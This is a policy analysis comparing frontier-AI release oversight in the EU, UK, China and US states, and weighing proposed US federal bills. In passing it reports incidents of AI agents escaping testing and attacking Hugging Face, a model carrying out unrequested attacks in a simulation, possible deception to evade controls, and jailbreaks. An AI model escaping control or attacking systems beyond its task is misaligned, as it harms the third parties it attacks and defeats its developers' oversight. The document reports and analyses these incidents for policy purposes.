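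It is unclear whether the Act covers those incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from testing, and lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which supports the companies' case, but the Code calls for developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission's case would be much stronger if an incident involved a model that Europeans could already use.

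The AI Office is also short of people. It had about 140 staff earlier this year, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Fortune (2026) reports that it was adding 38 more to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that this is far too few for the job, and cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. For now the office depends heavily on what developers write about themselves. In an open letter in November, three campaign groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

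### The United Kingdom

No British law requires a developer to show a frontier model to the government. UK AISI tests models before release because developers let it, and nothing happens to a company that refuses. Ministers have no special power to stop a release, so they can only ask developers to hold one back. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said developers should "not release the system" if they couldn't adequately control the risks, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

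AISI publishes a lot about its tests. It names the models, describes the exercises and conditions, and admits flaws in its setup. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has also made AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises results across many models, a regular publication. AISI withholds some details. Its report on safeguards, for example, gives the hours its testers needed to get past them but not the text of the attacks. Publishing this way can warn a bank that a new model is able to take over a corporate network without giving criminals instructions.

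Publication doesn't guarantee AISI access to the next model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test first. Narayan announced on 12 October that testing had resumed, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The magazine writes that the Trump administration had "blocked" access, but earlier accounts describe a request. Either way, Britain lost early access to some American models for a few weeks and had no legal grounds to object.

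A statute would only partly solve this problem. Parliament could forbid companies to sell untested models in Britain, and most developers would probably submit their models to keep British customers. But it couldn't easily make an American company submit a model that the company had decided to sell only in the United States, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The UK government has promised AI legislation for years without introducing a bill on frontier models. In August, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to require testing before deployment if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no movement towards such a bill under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

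In his October speech, Narayan made a narrower proposal to change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, so that organisations would report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She also noted that the reporting duty might fall only on victims, such as a hospital attacked by an AI agent. That would be odd, because the developer usually knows much more than the victim about why its model misbehaved. Hugging Face, for example, could not see the OpenAI test that its attackers came from.

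A bill before Parliament would go much further and ban artificial superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can circumvent or neutralise the human authorities responsible for it. The government would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support, which this one lacks. The definition would also be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to decide whether a model can defeat human control before anyone has seen it try.

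### China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and complete a filing before offering the mainland Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots, image generators and similar products. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio's guide for foreign companies, explains that a company must file if it built, retrained or hosts the model itself. A company that just connects its app to a model already on the register needs only a simpler local registration.

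China's filing process works much like licensing, because a company can't lawfully launch its service until the regulator accepts the filing. The company tests its own service, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office does its own checks before the national office decides. Officials can also order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

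#### What the assessment tests

A Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, business misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, harm to other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be accurate, such as medical advice. A national standard has since carried over most of the details in TC260-003.

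The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history and politics. The company also reads at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data and confirms that at least 96% are acceptable.

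The limit on refusals is sensible because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse everything. But the pass marks would be far too low for the dangers that worry American and British reviewers. A service can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which may be tolerable if those answers are rude or politically awkward, but not if they are working instructions for a biological weapon.

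The standard tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. A Chinese company could therefore complete its filing without anyone in government measuring how well its model can hack.

#### How many services get through

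By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing and another 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed it, compared with 124 in July and August (Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)) and 120 in May and June (TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)). The regulator now works at roughly twice its average pace since the rules took effect, which is about 32 filings a month.

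Even at two a day, advisers commonly tell applicants to allow several months for an answer. The official notices don't give waiting times. They also don't list companies that gave up or that officials rejected, so outsiders can't calculate how often the process stops a release.

Still, these numbers are evidence that a government can run prior approval on a large scale. China manages it partly because the companies do most of the testing and every service faces the same checklist. A review of a frontier model's hacking ability is harder to reduce to a checklist, but an American or European regulator would review perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year, not hundreds of services.

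#### Updates and published weights

The register also doesn't record most of what makes a frontier model dangerous. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records and found that they track families of models, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single "DeepSeek" entry, even though R1 was much better at reasoning. A developer could file a modest chatbot and later replace it with a far more capable one, and the register wouldn't show the change. Companies don't have to file services they use only internally, so the system wouldn't cover an accident during testing like OpenAI's.

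Publishing a model's weights doesn't appear to require a filing either, because the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a developer posts its weights online and another company uses them to run a chatbot for Chinese customers, the company running the chatbot has to file. The rules don't cover someone in Brazil who downloads the same weights. This makes sense if the aim is to control what people in China read, but it does very little about the risk that a published model might help a hacker anywhere in the world, and Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

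In China, an app must display the name of the model it uses and the model's filing or registration number. The regulator also publishes lists of the services, but not their test results. Users can therefore check that a chatbot completed the process, which is more than Americans can check about most models under the June order.

### US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

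Such a developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, with a summary of its risk assessment and the role of any outside testers. Nobody at a state agency has to read the report before the release. The law also requires confidential summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from models that the company is using internally. These summaries could be quite valuable because they cover models before any customer has them.

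Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. But loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack would still be reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but lawyers could dispute whether it met that test.

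California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 12 minutes of Anthropic's projected revenue for the second quarter of 2026. The law probably works more through embarrassment than through fines, since critics can check whether a company follows the safety plan it publishes. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, cited OpenAI's published plan when it accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the plan called for. OpenAI denied the accusation.

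New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar to SB 53, though stricter in places. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

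Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. These could make published plans considerably more reliable, because under SB 53 the public mostly has to take the developer's word that it is following its plan. An auditor who finds a problem can report it but can't hold back the model.

None of the three states has officials approve releases in advance. A developer might still delay a release because its report isn't ready, or because it hasn't finished a safeguard that its published plan commits it to, but in both cases the company controls the schedule. The federal government could also override these laws.

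### Open rules and private tests

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | A developer's agreement to testing | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | In California, more than 10²⁶ training operations; the main duties also depend on revenue |
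| What is due before release | Notification, risk assessment and, by launch, a Model Report that may be interim | Nothing | Security assessment and accepted filing | Published safety plan and, by launch, a report on the model |
| Who may stop a release | The Commission, in an emergency with an apparent breach, or by restricting or withdrawing the model later | Nobody, under AI law | The internet regulator | No state official in advance |
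| What the public can read | The rules and some summaries | Test results for named models | The rules and lists of services | Safety plans and model reports, with redactions |
| What has happened so far | Information requests since August 2026, with no known withdrawal or fine | Regular testing, interrupted in autumn 2026 | 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026 | Public disputes over whether companies follow their plans |

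How much a government publishes doesn't depend on how much power it has over releases. Britain publishes the most about what models can do, even though it can't stop a release, while China has that power and publishes almost nothing about the results. A country could combine British-style reports with a European-style power to withdraw a model, since neither interferes with the other.

None of these jurisdictions publishes live test questions or working attacks, but their laws and standards are public. China publishes its pass marks, while each company keeps its own question bank. The EU can stop a developer from recording the EU's tests, and the regulation that allows this is public. California lets companies redact details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.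 The White House could publish its seven-page framework on the same terms.

American officials have one reasonable argument for secrecy: the NSA's tests, unlike a Chinese content test, may draw on secret knowledge of how to break into foreign networks. But AISI also works with Britain's cyber security agency, and it still publishes results for models that can take over a network. No attacker is publicly known to have gained anything important from those reports. This doesn't prove that publishing is harmless, because a careful attacker wouldn't mention it, but the White House has offered even less evidence for keeping its procedure secret.

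## What would a law on model releases have to settle?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The most detailed bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency but wouldn't require developers to get approval before a release. Any such law has to settle which models it covers, who can stop one and on what evidence, and what happens if officials don't decide in time.

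### The bills and their chances

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. Its rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January has to start again.

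In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Losing his support could make those Republican votes much harder to win.

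The new majority hasn't settled on a plan. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released the outline of another bill in November. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

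Anthropic has written a bill too, and has been showing it to lawmakers. The table compares it with the two House texts.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research (from the company's June framework) |
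| Who can stop a model | Nobody, in the sponsors' summary | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| State laws | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years | Overrides duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Overrides some laws on the same three subjects |

### Which models the law covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts later training as well as the first run, so a company couldn't use extra training to get around the limit. But the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the limit but not lower it. That seems a mistake, because as training methods improve, more dangerous models can be built with less computing than the limit.

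The heavier duties depend on the developer's size. A large developer must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. Counting spending as well as revenue makes sense because a developer can build a frontier model before it has many customers. Size is easy to check, but a small company with a dangerous model would avoid most of the duties.

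A trigger based on a model's abilities would match the danger better but give developers less warning. De Mooy would use computing power as a first screen and tests of dangerous abilities to decide what follows. A developer would then know before training that it faced a review, though not how the review would turn out.

The law also has to define release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it lets another organisation use it, but not when it hands the model over mainly for evaluation. Anthropic would have had to report when it gave Mythos Preview to its partners for defensive work, but not when it gave the model to British government testers. If the partners had to keep the model confidential for security reasons, Anthropic could have sent the report to the Under Secretary and published it later.

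### Who can stop a model, and on what evidence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. One person could therefore act quickly, but that person would be a political appointee, holding the same post as the official who restricted Anthropic's models in June.

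Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before suspending a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other department could suspend one. A judge is better protected from political pressure than a cabinet secretary, but has no testers and would have to rely on whatever the two sides brought to court, perhaps while a dangerous model was still online. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Homeland Security Secretary, but only when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The Secretary could therefore act only after some of the harm had happened.

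A high standard of evidence protects developers from officials who panic or bear a grudge, but reviewers can rarely meet it in thirty days. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra found that the model carried out unrequested attacks in a simulation. This is a serious problem, but it is hard to say whether it amounts to an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage.

One solution is to accept weaker evidence for a short delay than for a long one. The FRONTIER Act does this to some extent. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days and would need a written finding that states its factual basis. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

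Instead of banning a whole model, the Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or ways of getting access. An order could also depend on whether the developer had certain safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could limit a model's strongest hacking tools to customers whose identity the developer had checked, and leave access to the rest of the model unchanged. That would work well for a hosted model but would do little about weights the developer had already published.

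All of these remedies apply only once a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps earlier. The bill's text supports that criticism. A verifier can recommend a fix, and a very large developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, but the bill sets no specific penalty for not making the fix.

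### What happens when time runs out

If a law makes developers wait for a review, it has to specify what happens when the reviewers miss their deadline. De Mooy wants developers to be allowed to release the model by default. Officials who wanted more time would have to cite a specific legal power and give their reasons. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval.

Suppose companies submit 30 models a year to an agency that can properly review only 20. If the law lets companies release a model once the review deadline passes, ten models reach the public each year without a full review. If the law requires approval before every release, ten models are left waiting after the first year and twenty after the second. Twenty models are a full year's work for the agency, so even a harmless model submitted then would wait about a year, and companies and their customers would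 press the agency to approve models faster.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. Congress could therefore let developers release hosted models when the deadline passes, but require approval before they publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period for either kind of release. The developer's report is due before or at launch, and publishing the weights can require a new report.

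### Appeals, disclosure and money

A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that the evidence supported it. This is far more than Anthropic got in June. But the Secretary, or someone the Secretary picked, would run the hearing, whereas De Mooy wants an appeal to a different authority.

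No court could review an order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. This would stop a judge from putting a dangerous model back online after a hurried review of the evidence. But a company could also lose its main product for up to 45 days without any judge considering whether the Secretary had the facts right. The law could instead let a court review provisional orders within a few days, while leaving them in force until it ruled.

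The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but would not have to publish provisional ones. Congress would get copies of both within three days. It would learn much less about safety incidents, since the FRONTIER Act would give it only anonymised yearly summaries of them, starting in 2028. The AI Incident Reporting Act would address this by requiring the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

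All of this requires staff. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, for three years, along with fees from companies and permission to pay experts more than normal government salaries. Congress would still have had to provide the money. The FRONTIER Act includes no such sum, and its only fees cover the cost of a register of large developers.

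Developers would pay their own verifiers. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls a similar arrangement in Anthropic's draft a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit the problem by licensing verifiers and revoking the licence of any whose approved models turn out not to be safe enough. Developers could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier. Congress could prevent this by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and bill the developers.

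### Whether state laws survive

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the ban is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers.

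The June draft would have preempted more state laws, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the present floor for state rules into a federal ceiling. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the preemption.

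The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that number probably exaggerates the burden of frontier safety rules, because many state AI laws have nothing to do with frontier models. Still, a company that has to report the same accident to three states on different forms has a fair complaint.

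Trahan's revision, which she summarised on 19 November, would override only weaker state laws. Someone would have to decide which laws are weaker, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is plainly stricter than a 15-day one. But if a state required a short report within 24 hours and the federal law required a detailed one within 72, lawyers could argue for years about which protects people better.

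The federal rule is sometimes stricter. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts loss of control over a model as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Under the Act, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours of having good reason to think it had lost control of its agents.

### What companies, the White House and critics want

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay in early June that government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without an outside assessment or published reasons.

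Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than the essay. It requires more than an unacceptable risk, since the danger must be imminent and meet the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One good reason to agree that it is weaker is that it requires going to court first.

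In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision. In September, the company called for mandatory national rules. A developer that already shows its models to the government has an obvious interest in making its competitors do the same. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but legislators should expect large companies to prefer rules that they can meet easily and smaller ones can't.

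The Trump administration objects to anything that might slow developers down. Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", CNA reports. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state rules. It had already written to Utah's Senate calling a state bill that required safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Delay is a reasonable objection to compulsory approval, but a much weaker one to the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer launch a model on the day it publishes its report.

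Other critics would regulate how people use AI. Obernolte, who also wrote the FRONTIER Act, argued in MeriTalk's *Obernolte* that the same model could be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. Regulators who already know medicine or aviation could check each use with testing tools from CAISI. This makes sense for pacemakers, whose manufacturers need permission from the Food and Drug Administration, but it does much less about hacking, because criminals don't ask a regulator before they use a model.

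A liability law would let victims sue after a model causes harm. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would create grounds to sue developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Hugging Face might have had a stronger claim against OpenAI under such a law. With liability, no official would have to predict what a model might do, and the company that knows the model best would have a financial reason to be careful.

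Liability works as long as the company can pay. Damage of $1 billion equals about eight days of Anthropic's projected revenue for the second quarter of 2026. But no company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, which is why *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for licensing before deployment. A law could also combine the two, with liability for ordinary harms and a power to prevent very large ones.

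### The events of June 2026 under two laws

Suppose the United States had passed one of two laws by spring 2026. Under the first, a developer may release a model 30 days after submitting it unless officials object in writing. After that, officials can restrict the model only through the emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act. Under the second, a developer needs approval to release a model, and officials have no deadline for deciding. They can suspend the approval if a problem appears, and any important change to the safeguards also needs approval.

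Anthropic submits Fable 5 on 10 May, so the 30 days end on 9 June, the day the model actually launched. Amazon reports its narrow jailbreak on 11 June. Anthropic has a new filter ready by 30 June, as it did in reality.

| Date | Automatic clearance | Affirmative approval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | If officials have not objected, Fable launches | Fable launches only if officials have approved it |
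| 12 June | Fable stays online unless the Commerce Secretary issues an order | Fable goes offline if officials suspend the approval |
| 30 June | Anthropic installs the new filter, or applies to have any order lifted and gets an answer by 14 July | Anthropic applies for approval of the new filter, with no deadline for an answer |
| What users experience | No interruption without an order; with one, an outage until 27 July at the latest, unless a final order follows | An outage until officials approve the fix, or 30 July if that takes another 30 days |

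Before the launch, the two laws would probably have led to the same result if officials had finished their review on time. Fable's safeguards had held up well in testing, so an agency would have had little reason to refuse approval. If officials had been too busy to finish, Fable would have launched on 9 June under the first law and stayed unreleased under the second.

After Amazon's report, the first law would have required the Secretary to explain how the jailbreak could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The public evidence about the jailbreak fell far short of showing that it could. The Secretary could have argued that a worse jailbreak might follow, but would have needed some evidence that one was imminent.

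Anthropic's best-known defence, that other models could do the same things, might have helped less than it expected. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but it doesn't count general-purpose AI models as a source. Anthropic would have done better to show that the flaws were already public knowledge.

If the Secretary had issued an order anyway, Fable could have been offline for longer, because a provisional order could have lasted 45 days and the actual restriction lasted 18. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day, the order would have lapsed by 19 July unless the Secretary made it final. Under the law, Anthropic would have received reasons for the order, a list of conditions for ending it and an expiry date, but Fable would not necessarily have returned sooner.

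The Secretary could also have chosen a milder measure, such as limiting the affected coding tasks to customers whose identity Anthropic had checked. Most users would then have kept access to Fable, though some programmers would have had requests refused until the new filter was ready.

The approval law would also delay repairs. If officials decided that the jailbreak was minor and left Fable online, Anthropic would still need their permission to install the better filter, and users would spend another month with the weaker one. Such a law would need an exception for urgent fixes, with review afterwards.

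Congress would also have to decide whether officials could get around the new law by using another one. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have sent the same letter in June by arguing that he was acting for a different reason, his concern about foreign military intelligence.
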